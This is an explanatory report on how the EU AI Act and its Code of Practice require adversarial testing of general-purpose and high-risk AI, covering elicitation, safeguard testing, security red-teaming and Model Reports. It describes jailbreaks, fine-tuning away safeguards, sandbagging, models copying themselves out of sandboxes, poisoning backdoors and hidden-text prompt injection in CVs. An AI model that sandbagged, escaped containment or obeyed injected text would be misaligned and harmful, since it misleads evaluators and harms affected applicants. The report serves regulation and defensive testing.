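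### Open-weight and modified models

Some developers publish a model's parameters, or "weights", for anyone to download. The Act exempts free and open-source models from several documentation duties, but the exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. An open-weight model above the threshold therefore needs the same adversarial testing as a closed one. The case for testing before release is stronger for open-weight models because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies.

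People who modify someone else's model rarely take over the duty. Under the guidelines, they become the provider of the modified model if they change it significantly, and the indicator of a significant change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose the bank from the earlier sections fine-tunes the 405-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of customer conversations. This takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, while a third of the original compute is about 1.3 × 10^25, more than 5,000 times as much. The bank therefore does not have to test the model for systemic risks. If it could not find out or estimate the original compute, it would use a third of 10^25 as the threshold instead and would still be far below it.

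The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the criterion. This is reasonable for the bank. But a short fine-tuning run can also remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and someone who republishes a model modified this way will normally be far below the one-third threshold too. The original developer then has to anticipate such changes in its own tests. The guidelines suggest this, since they excuse the original developer only from foreseeing how the large modifications will change the risk.

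### Is training compute a good trigger?

Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and riskier, and a developer can estimate training compute before training begins, when capabilities can't yet be measured. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes a threshold as a way to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, such as evaluations. On this view, the threshold need not be very accurate, because the evaluations then give a more precise assessment.

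At first, the compute threshold also spared small companies. In 2024, training a model at this level cost tens of millions of euros, and only a handful of companies were building such models (European Commission, *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, 2024). By early 2025, around 20 models appeared to be above the threshold, according to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass it in the following months.

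Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, and that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26, which would exclude the 405-billion-parameter model. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation, and Article 51 instructs it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The July 2026 text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

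Raising the threshold would reduce the paperwork but would not address dangerous models that fall below it. Better training methods produce more capable models from the same compute. Developers can also let a model compute for longer when answering, which often improves the result without adding to training compute. *Beyond Training* (2026) found no duty tied to this "inference" compute in any of the threshold regimes it compared. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* also quotes the concern that companies will design models to fall just under the threshold without making them less dangerous.

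The threshold also depends on figures that companies report themselves. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), part of the Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, discusses possible checks, including whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters.

Most of these objections are stronger against using compute as the only test than against using it as a first filter. Under the Act, a company can rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below it. Designation is the weaker correction, because the Commission has to learn about the model first. Under the Commission's guidelines, only the compute criteria currently trigger a notification, so a company that trains a model with 9 × 10^24 floating-point operations has no duty to notify. *Governing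 AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) expects the threshold to matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite cutoff while the rest of the Act's wording is vague. That seems right, and it makes an outdated threshold a real problem.

### Article 55(1)(a), phrase by phrase

*Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires the provider of a model in this class to "perform model evaluation", "including" adversarial testing. A company that ran only benchmarks would therefore breach the duty, however good the scores. The wording does not specifically require red teaming, which is one form of adversarial testing, so automated attacks might also satisfy it.

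The evaluation must follow "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but the EU has no official standards for this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. "Standardised" could also mean methods that many developers share, such as a published set of attack prompts. Annex XI supports this looser reading because it allows companies to document "other evaluation methodologies" where they do not use public protocols.

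Adversarial testing is also less suited to standardisation than benchmarks are. If every developer runs the same attacks, regulators can compare the results, but developers can train their models to resist those particular attacks. A workable standard would probably have to specify the testers' access, time and reporting, but let them devise their own attacks.

"State of the art" means the required effort grows as methods improve. A set of attack prompts that was adequate in 2024 may not be enough for a model that can browse the web and write its own software. The phrase does not identify who sets the current standard. The European Commission plans to take into account that outside evaluators are still developing their methods and may be inconsistent at first.

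The company must conduct and document "adversarial testing of the model", so undocumented tests do not meet the duty, however good they are. Because the duty covers testing "of the model", it does not extend to the bank's finished chatbot.

The Act requires this testing "with a view to identifying and mitigating systemic risks". It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale. The effect can come from the model's reach or from harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The forged payslip from the first section probably does not qualify, since much weaker models can help with that. Help with a biological weapon plainly could. Discrimination is harder to classify because it affects fundamental rights and can spread widely, but weak models discriminate too,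 so a company could argue that the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

"With a view to" describes the purpose of the tests, so a company does not break the rule just because its testers missed something. If they find a systemic risk, Article 55(1)(b) separately requires the company to assess and mitigate it.

### Timing, testers and records

Article 55 does not specify when companies must run the tests. The European Commission's *Recital 114* page adds that companies should evaluate a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", and that adversarial testing can be "internal or independent external". Recitals help courts interpret the articles but do not create duties. Even if this one were binding, a company could use only its own staff for the tests.

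The Commission's guidelines go further on timing, counting a model's lifecycle from its main training run. They call for companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout that lifecycle, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before key decisions. Testing could therefore begin while a model is still in training, a stage that Australia's guardrail 4 does not cover.

It is less clear whether the duty applies if the company never sells the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. But the European Commission counts some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the company needs the model to provide a service to others. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that companies cannot assume in-house models are exempt. The article appeared after OpenAI's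 models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to OpenAI's report, a research model used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. A company might describe such a model as pure research, while a regulator might point out that it helps build the products the company sells.

Annex XI requires the company to describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, metrics and results, and how it identified the model's limitations. The company must also describe its measures for internal or external adversarial testing, but only "where applicable", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. This qualifier is odd because Article 55 makes adversarial testing compulsory for every model in the class. The most likely explanation is loose drafting, and an annex about documentation is a weak basis for claiming an exemption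 from the article. The company must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the Act does not require the company to publish it.

### What the wording leaves open

Like Australia's guardrail 4, Article 55(1)(a) sets no minimum for testers' time, expertise or access. It also sets no minimum for elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full abilities. A company whose own engineers attacked only the public version for a week could argue that it had complied, although its testing might not meet the article's "state of the art" requirement.

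Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects that companies still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose these as decisions. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would help outsiders see such choices, for example that a company stopped testing after a week, without dictating them.

Companies also largely choose which threats to test for. The definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover election manipulation, attacks on power grids and much else, and Article 55 does not list specific threats to test. *Beyond Training* cites the legal criticism that this leaves private companies to define critical risks. The Code of Practice fills much of this gap for companies that follow it.

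For everyone else, the AI Office will have to settle such questions case by case. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Talking to the engineers is probably the quickest way to improve a weak test. But the information companies submit is confidential under the Act, so other developers may never learn what the Office accepted as enough.

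The largest gap in Article 55 is that it sets no measurable level of acceptable risk for releasing a model. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that no major framework has defined "acceptable risk" in measurable terms. Australia's voluntary standard at least rules out deploying a system that fails its acceptance criteria. Article 55 has no such rule, although the Commission can restrict or recall a model. Suppose a red team gets a new model to produce detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus. The developer has to mitigate that risk, so it adds a filter that stops 95% of the team's next attempts. Article 55 does not settle whether 95% is enough to release the model.

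## How the EU Code of Practice says models should be tested

A single clause in Article 55 sets out the duty to test the most capable models. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) turns that duty into a procedure for companies that sign the Code. The chapter contains ten commitments, and most of its technical requirements for testing are in Appendix 3.

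The Code lists red teaming as one example of a testing method but does not require it by name. However, companies must include open-ended testing, in which testers look for behaviour that nobody predicted, and must check whether their safeguards hold up against people who try to defeat them. A company could hardly do both without some form of red teaming.

### Risks and scenarios

A company goes through the full process before it puts a model on the EU market, starting with a list of risks. The list always includes the four risks that the Code names, such as cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The company then looks for other risks that fit the Act's definition of systemic risk.

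To find them, it considers what the model can do (its capabilities), what it tends to do (its propensities) and what its surroundings allow (its affordances, such as internet access). A model with modest hacking skills and free use of tools may be more dangerous than a more skilled one that can only answer questions.

For each risk, the company writes scenarios that describe how the harm could come about. The number of scenarios and their level of detail only have to be "appropriate". For cyber offence, a scenario might describe five criminals with some programming experience who use the model to find unknown flaws in software that many hospitals run, and then attack 40 hospitals in one night.

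The developer also gathers information that does not depend on its own model, such as records of past attacks on hospitals, forecasts and the abilities of competing models. This information has to inform the tests. If the records show that such groups often get into one computer but fail to reach the rest of the network, the developer should test whether the model helps them reach it.

### Scientific rigour

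Appendix 3 requires tests to have "high scientific and technical rigour". This means they must have internal validity (the result is accurate in the test setting), external validity (the result is a fair guide to what the model would do elsewhere) and reproducibility (other people can repeat the test and get consistent results).

Suppose the developer builds 15 simulated hospital networks and the model breaks into six of them, or 40%. With so few networks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20% to 64%. If the model broke into 60 of 150 networks, the interval would narrow to about 33% to 48%. Samwald and colleagues list a large enough sample as one way to show internal validity. They also list keeping test material out of the training data and reading what the model did instead of relying on the score.

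For external validity, the developer should document how the simulation differs from a real hospital. For example, the simulated networks are easier targets if they have no security staff watching for intruders.

Open-ended red teaming is hard to make reproducible. Testers can save the prompts that worked so that others can rerun them, but nobody can rerun days of improvised searching. A red team that found nothing therefore leaves less for others to check.

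### Elicitation that matches the likely misusers

A model can also score badly because of weak elicitation, meaning the testers failed to bring out its full capabilities. To avoid this, they can give the model more computing time, better tools or a scaffold, which is software that helps it plan and act over many steps. They can also refine the prompts or fine-tune the model.

The Code requires elicitation that is at least "state of the art". Its glossary defines "best practice" as what developers of these models generally accept, and "state of the art" as going beyond that. A company therefore cannot defend a weak test by showing that its competitors test the same way.

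Testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's capabilities as the people who would misuse it in the scenario being tested. They must also test the model the way the company expects customers to use it, including with the tools customers would connect. If the scenario involves five criminals who would give the model hacking software, let it run for hours and try again when it failed, the testers have to do the same. If the company plans to publish the model's weights, the criminals could also fine-tune it, so the testers should too.

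Retries make a large difference. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 10%, the chance of at least one success is 10% for one attempt, about 72% for 12 and about 96% for 30, so a company that reports only first attempts can make a dangerous model look harmless. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a model may make the same mistake every time, so testers should run the attempts instead of relying on the formula.

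More computing time does not always improve a model's test results. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse on cyber tests in its Deep Think mode than without it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google tested both settings, and would have underestimated the model's cyber capabilities if it had tested only Deep Think, the seemingly more powerful one.

Companies must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers. A model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill being tested.

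The matching rule has a weakness because the company writes the scenarios itself. If those scenarios include only unskilled amateurs, the company only has to match that level of skill. The separate "state of the art" requirement limits this problem, but it is vaguer and harder for a regulator to check.

### Testing whether safeguards can be defeated

The developer also has to attack its own safeguards. The more its release decision depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the tests must be. If the developer justifies releasing the hospital-hacking model on the grounds that a filter blocks hacking requests, it has to test that filter with more than a few well-known attack prompts.

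Appendix 3 gives two examples of such attacks: jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards, usually through prompts) and fine-tuning the model to remove its safeguards. The company must consider whether a safeguard works as planned, how far people have already got round it, and how likely its protection is to change, since a filter that stops every attack today may fail when someone publishes a new one.

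Like Article 55, the Code sets no pass mark for a safeguard, but the developer must explain in writing to the AI Office why the safeguard is good enough.

### Staff, access and 20 business days

The requirements for testers are much more specific than anything in Australia's guardrail 4 or Article 55. A team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, so the hospital test needs people who understand both language models and network attacks. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of qualifications: a relevant PhD, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a test method that is either published and peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years of relevant work.

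The team needs adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activations, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. That version is often a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. Without it, testers may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. The team also needs relevant information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) and past test results.

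Testers must have enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests. The Code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of an appropriate period for most systemic risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a team that reruns a finished benchmark could reasonably take less time, while one that has to build 150 hospital networks for its tests would need more. The figure is still useful because a company that allows only three days now has to explain why.

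The company must also pay for long and repeated test runs, and for engineers who can fix software bugs that lower the model's score. In most cases, independent external evaluators must also test the model.

### From results to a release decision

After the tests, the company models how the harm could unfold and estimates its probability and severity. The estimate can be in words or numbers. For the hospital scenario, the company could write "unlikely, but with high impact" or give a percentage and a sum in euros.

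The company then compares the risk with limits it set in advance in its Safety and Security Framework, a document that covers all its models. It must have the framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. For each of the four specified risks, the framework must contain measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

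OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as the company's public summary under the Code, defines three tiers of cyber-offence capability. A model in the lowest tier offers no more help than public resources do, or helps with known methods of attack. A model reaches the second tier if it gives small organisations a substantial boost, for example by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. A model in the third tier, when equipped with tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack given only a general goal.

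These tiers are clearer than a promise to be careful, but words such as "substantial", "reasonably" and "many" are hard to measure. OpenAI therefore decides in advance which test scores indicate that a model may have reached a tier. Staff then consider other evidence, including red teaming by human experts, and make what the company calls a holistic judgement. Relying on judgement is probably unavoidable, since no single score measures the ability to attack a hospital, but it makes the decision harder for outsiders to check.

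The Code also requires a safety margin in case elicitation was weak, capabilities later improve or safeguards fail. Suppose the developer's next tier starts when a model can break into half of the simulated networks. Its model broke into 40%, but with only 15 networks, the true rate could easily be above 50%. Customers may also connect better tools after release. The developer should either test on more networks or treat the model as having reached the tier. OpenAI has done the latter when it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and it treats a one-time elicitation result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

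If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not develop the model further, use it or sell it. It can add safeguards, limit access to vetted users or hold the model back, and must then repeat the process from the first step.

For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a test system and retrieve a hidden text. It also used 15 simulated networks and an open-ended search for flaws in widely used, well-protected software. According to the Future of Life Institute, the model made meaningful progress but could not independently produce a complete working attack on hardened real-world targets. OpenAI rated the model "High" but below "Critical" under its older Preparedness Framework, and released it with safeguards.

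OpenAI's published framework falls short on harmful manipulation, another of the four specified risks, because it has no tiers for it. The company calls this area exploratory and thinks it can handle the risk better by monitoring models after release. Manipulation is hard to measure in a laboratory, so OpenAI may be right about the science, but the Code allows other criteria in place of tiers only for risks outside the specified four. The unredacted framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more.

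CSET (2025), a think tank at Georgetown University, points out that companies decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. It sees setting limits in advance as a safeguard, because a company cannot then adjust its tolerance at the moment of release. However, companies can update their frameworks without the AI Office's approval, as long as they explain each change and send the office the new version within five business days. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if they approached their red lines.

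The Code also covers who makes these decisions inside the company. A company can comply, for example, by having risks monitored by an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says this division of responsibilities is the part of the commitment that most needs clarification, and offers companies a checklist. The *AI Safety Index* recommends that OpenAI go further and stop its leadership from overriding the company's Safety Advisory Group.

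### Red-teaming the company's own security

The Code uses the term "red-teaming" a second time in Appendix 4, where the red team attacks the company instead of the model. It might try to enter a data centre with a borrowed badge or reach the model's weights from an employee's laptop. The purpose is to prevent theft, because someone who steals the weights can remove the safeguards and use the model freely.

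The company must first define which attackers it wants to keep out, including at least insiders and outside groups that are not working for a state. The glossary describes such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must then arrange "frequent red-teaming", as appropriate to the risk, to check its network and physical access controls for gaps. It can use another method that achieves the same goal.

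Neither exercise can replace the other, because a model that refuses every hacking request may have its weights stored on a badly protected server, and a model with perfectly protected weights may still comply with hacking requests. Unlike the model tests, the security rules do not apply to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it.

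The two kinds of red teaming overlap when the model itself is the security threat. The Code counts AI models as possible insider threats and requires sandboxes (closed computing environments) to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out. A team testing a sandbox has to consider how the particular model could escape, so it needs both security specialists and people who know the model.

### What goes into the Model Report

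The company collects its results in a Model Report for the AI Office. It must explain in detail why the risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would change that. For the hospital scenario, it might write that the risks would no longer be acceptable if somebody published a reliable way to get around the filter.

The report must include all test results relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and describe how the testers ran and scored each test and how they elicited the model's capabilities. It also covers the resources the testers had, the limitations of the safeguards and the company's plans for the model over the next six months. The AI Office can therefore tell whether a low score came from four weeks of testing a helpful-only model or a few hours of testing the public version.

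For each relevant test, the company must attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Five samples show what a test looks like, but they will rarely include an uncommon failure. If 1% of the runs contain something alarming, five random samples have only about a 5% chance of including one of those runs. The company must therefore also include any run that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and supply many more samples if the AI Office asks for them.

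The AI Office receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but does not have to approve it first. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the reasons for release and any material changes to the general risk landscape. It need not include the detailed test results, so the Office may not see them until three weeks after the model's release.

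The public may never see a company's report on its tests, since the company has to publish a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. CSET criticises this because it leaves outsiders little chance to scrutinise the tests.

### When to test again

The Code is more explicit than Australia's guardrail 4 about when to repeat tests. Companies must run lighter tests throughout a model's life, at points they choose in advance, such as when it reaches a certain amount of training compute or is released more widely. Some of these points can fall during training, which is when OpenAI's agent got into the Medicare portal. But the lighter tests don't have to meet the standards of Appendix 3, so they may miss a lot.

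A company must repeat the full process and update its report when it has reasonable grounds to think its case for release no longer holds. These grounds can include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving a similar model from another company. They can also include new tools, more computing time for answers, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. If the company changes the model, it must complete the new assessment before releasing the change.

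Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances are unchanged or a more capable model will replace it within a month. They also don't have to repeat tests whose results are still valid. In the hospital scenario, the developer could keep its simulated networks and test only the model's new ability to control a web browser.

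### Relief for "similarly safe or safer" models

A company has fewer duties if its new model is no riskier than one that already counts as safe. The older model, or "safe reference model", must either have completed the full process or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. The company must also know the older model in detail and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

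The new model must then meet three conditions: the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and it has no known differences that would materially increase the risk. The company can ignore tiny differences in score and small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

If the model qualifies, the company doesn't need to use external evaluators or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates. The company still has to do its own testing. If the older model later loses its safe status, the company has six months to find another reference model or do everything it had skipped.

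This is sensible for a cheaper, smaller version of an existing model. But the benchmark condition is weak when models already score near the maximum. Anthropic has acknowledged that the latest models solve nearly all existing capture-the-flag tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96% of one set on the first attempt. Two models that both score close to 100% may differ greatly in the harm they could do to a hospital. The Code requires benchmarks to be "state of the art", so a regulator could argue that such a benchmark no longer qualifies, but someone has to raise the objection.

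Small increases in capability can also add up if each new model becomes the reference for the next. For example, five increases of two percentage points add up to ten points. The company still has to judge the total risk acceptable each time, but it could release several generations of models without an outside evaluation.

### What companies disclose about elicitation

Companies send their full test results to the AI Office in confidence, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies choose to publish. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *EU AI Code of Practice Safety and Security* compared eight companies' published methods with Appendix 3.2, which covers elicitation. The institute's 2026 index repeats the comparison for nine companies, using evidence up to 3 June 2026.

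| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: extra compute, scaffolds, tools, repeated prompting, helpful-only versions | Claude Opus 4.7: extra compute, scaffolds with tools, helpful-only versions |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: extra compute, tools; other methods without naming the tests | GPT-5.5: extra compute, scaffolds with tools; versions with fewer refusals for outside researchers |
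| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro: scaffolds, tools, repeated attempts, prompt engineering | Gemini 3.1 Pro: extra compute, scaffolds with tools, multi-turn prompting |
| Meta | Llama 4: nothing | Muse Spark: extra compute, scaffolds with tools, management of long tasks, helpful-only versions |
| xAI | Grok 4: nothing | Grok 4.1: versions without safeguards |
| DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing | Nothing |
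| Mistral | Not assessed | Mistral Large 3: nothing |

Five companies now describe some elicitation methods, up from three. Meta improved the most, although it has not signed the Code, while Mistral has signed all of it and published nothing about elicitation. That doesn't mean Mistral has breached the Code, because signatories must inform the AI Office, not the public. But it does mean the public can learn little about how a company tests its models from the fact that it signed.

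A developer can disclose more without being clearer. Part of Google's entry comes from a report on the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so readers cannot be sure that every method was used on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google also changed the newer model after its final round of safety tests, though it described the changes.

The published methods also leave doubts about how closely the testers matched likely misusers. Anthropic ran its cyber tests of Claude Opus 4.7 at the default effort setting and without the model's thinking mode, although the model could reason step by step through a separate tool. An attacker could choose a higher effort setting. This hardly matters for tests the model already passes, but results on harder tests, such as taking over a web browser, may understate what a determined attacker could achieve.

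The companies' figures are also hard to compare. On capture-the-flag tests, OpenAI counted a success if any of 12 attempts worked, Anthropic reported the success rate for single attempts, and Meta gave results for between one and 30 attempts. As the formula above shows, the same model could score 10% on single attempts and 72% if any of 12 attempts counts.

### Drafters, companies and critics

The final text has ten commitments on safety and security, down from 16 in the third draft of March 2025, which already singled out the same four risks. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chapter's chairs and vice-chairs describe difficult trade-offs and legal constraints over several rounds of drafting, with comments from companies, civil society and independent experts. They still consider the result the best framework of its kind in the world.

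The drafters also assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules, which helps explain the demanding standards. A company that spends hundreds of millions on a model can afford four weeks of specialist testing for each major risk, while a start-up just above the compute threshold may struggle to. Smaller companies may give less detail in their Model Reports, but the drafters would rather the Commission keep the group small, for example by updating the threshold.

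The drafters also want the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. They recommend 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit. That seems reasonable, since much depends on whether someone at the Office can tell from a Model Report that the elicitation was weak.

Companies helped write the Code they now follow. A July 2025 update to OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) describes the company's part in drafting it. Their involvement probably made the requirements more practical, and may also have helped preserve companies' freedom to choose their own scenarios and limits.

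Outside researchers, including Martino Lena, mostly object to that freedom, although CSET considers the chapter much stricter than companies' practices in 2025. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological tests are hard to compare because companies use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. It also finds that companies pay less consistent attention to special forms of access, such as programmes for trusted users.

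Common reporting formats would solve part of this problem without requiring every red team to use the same attacks. For example, companies could agree to report success rates for 1, 10 and 30 attempts. The signatories could discuss this in their existing taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. The European Commission says the taskforce exists to help signatories apply the Code coherently.

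## What the EU AI Act asks of high-risk systems

Article 55 and the Code of Practice cover models. A product that uses AI for hiring or lending falls under a separate part of the EU AI Act, Chapter III, which doesn't contain the terms "red teaming" or "adversarial testing". The nearest phrase is "adversarial examples", which Article 15 lists among the attacks these products should withstand. Article 9 requires testing, but against thresholds that providers choose.

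The Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use. Annex III lists stand-alone uses such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The class also includes safety components of regulated products such as lifts. The bank's chatbot is outside the class while it only answers questions, but would fall into it if it began to assess customers' creditworthiness. Australia's guardrail 4 does almost the reverse. It calls for adversarial tests of a café's chatbot but not of a purpose-built credit-scoring model.

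Suppose a software firm sells a tool that ranks job applications. The firm fine-tuned a licensed language model on 10,000 past applications and recruiters' ratings of them. The firm is the provider, and the employers who buy the tool are deployers.

### Thresholds and foreseeable misuse in Article 9

Under Article 9, the firm must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout the tool's life. These include risks from normal use and from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. An obvious example is an employer who lets the tool reject people automatically, although its instructions call for a human decision. An applicant who hides instructions to the tool in a CV is a less certain example, because the applicant is arguably not "using"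 the tool.

The firm must test the tool before selling it, and at earlier stages as appropriate. It tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined in advance and suited to the tool's purpose. For example, it could require the tool to give both applications the same rank in at least 97% of pairs that differ only in the applicant's name.

If 195 of the 200 pairs match, the tool scores 97.5% and passes. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 99%, so the true rate could easily be below the threshold. Article 9 doesn't specify whether the firm has to allow for this uncertainty. It also doesn't set the threshold, although the firm must judge the remaining risk acceptable.

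These tests resemble Australia's acceptance criteria and share their main weakness of looking only for harms that somebody has already identified. Article 9 partly corrects for this by requiring the firm to update its risk assessment with what it learns after the sale.

### The four attacks in Article 15

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that the Act turns some of its ethical principles for AI into binding requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15 distinguishes robustness, which concerns accidents, from cybersecurity, which concerns attacks. The European Commission's *Article 15* page summarises the robustness requirement as resilience to "errors, inconsistencies and faults". A CV-screening tool would need robustness to handle a badly scanned CV and cybersecurity to resist one written to fool it.

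For cybersecurity, a high-risk system must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider's technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures against four kinds of attack. *prEN 18282* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, gives the most detailed official definitions of these attacks so far.

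**Data poisoning** means manipulating the data a model learns from. If the hiring tool retrains every month on recruiters' ratings, someone with a recruiter's account could give top marks to every applicant from one college. To test for this, the firm can train a second copy of the tool with 100 poisoned records among the 10,000 and compare its rankings with those of the clean copy. It should also see whether its data checks catch the 100 records. The firm can do this only with its own fine-tuning data, because it has no control over how the licensed model was trained.

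**Model poisoning** means tampering with the model or with a pre-trained component that others build on. A poisoned model might behave normally until an application contains an odd phrase, and then rank that application first. The firm can plant such a backdoor in a copy of the model and check whether its screening finds it. If the screening misses the backdoor, the firm has found a weakness in it. Detecting the backdoor is weaker evidence that the screening works, since a real attacker could choose from countless phrases and would hide the backdoor better.

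**Adversarial examples** are inputs designed to make a model err. Testers take applications that the tool ranks correctly, alter them and count the changes:

attack success rate = rankings that the attack changes ÷ correctly ranked applications attacked

If a hidden sentence in white text moves 120 of 1,000 weak applications onto the shortlist, the attack's success rate is 12%. Testers should try several hidden sentences on each application and count the application as vulnerable if any of them works, because an applicant can also try several.

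The CEN-CENELEC draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" that causes significantly different behaviour, which is narrower than the Act's wording suggests. The usual example is a noise pattern that makes an image classifier fail. Hidden instructions in a CV fall under a separate entry, "indirect prompt injection". A provider who tested only for small perturbations would miss the easiest way to trick a tool that reads text.

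**Confidentiality attacks** extract secret information, such as training data, the model's parameters or its hidden instructions. One type, membership inference, reveals whether a person's record was in the training data. To test for it, the firm can give testers 500 records from the training data and 500 others, and ask them to tell which is which by querying the tool. Guessing would get about half right. If the testers can identify 50 people with certainty and have to guess the other 950, they get about 52.5% right, which looks harmless even though 50 people are exposed. The firm should therefore also report how many records the testers identified with high confidence.

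Article 15 also lists "model flaws", which CEN-CENELEC define as weaknesses in design, configuration or implementation that exist whether or not anyone attacks the system.

The developer of the licensed model may have done adversarial testing under Article 55. But that testing covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and is unlikely to reveal whether applicants can get a job interview by hiding white text in their résumés.

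### What the firm has to write down

The firm must draw up technical documentation before it sells the tool, and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, including the test procedures and data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and any potentially discriminatory effects. The firm must also include its test logs and all its test reports, even those with bad results, and the people responsible must date and sign them.

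The annex is less demanding about attacks. It lists "cybersecurity measures put in place" as a separate item, so a provider might describe only its access controls. However, the metrics must also cover compliance with the Act's other relevant requirements for high-risk systems, including resistance to attack.

One item on the practical checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* is whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under "difficult or imperfect conditions". These conditions need not involve an adversary, so a firm could satisfy the item with recorded tests on a few hundred blurred scans.

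Smaller companies may use a simplified form of the documentation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the July 2026 amendment, known as the "digital omnibus", also simplifies documentation duties for small mid-cap companies.

### Who checks the documentation

Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. For most of the uses in Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its technical documentation, quality management and monitoring plans against the requirements, then signs a declaration of conformity. Nobody outside the provider has to see the test reports before the system is first used, although regulators can demand them later.

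Biometric systems, such as facial recognition, are the main exception in Annex III. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards (discussed below) or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. This is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to do so.

A notified body starts with the provider's documents and can then require more evidence or tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must run adequate tests itself, as appropriate. It can also get access to the trained model and its parameters, but only as a last resort. An assessor who found no adversarial tests in the file of a face-recognition system could therefore ask the provider for some or run them.

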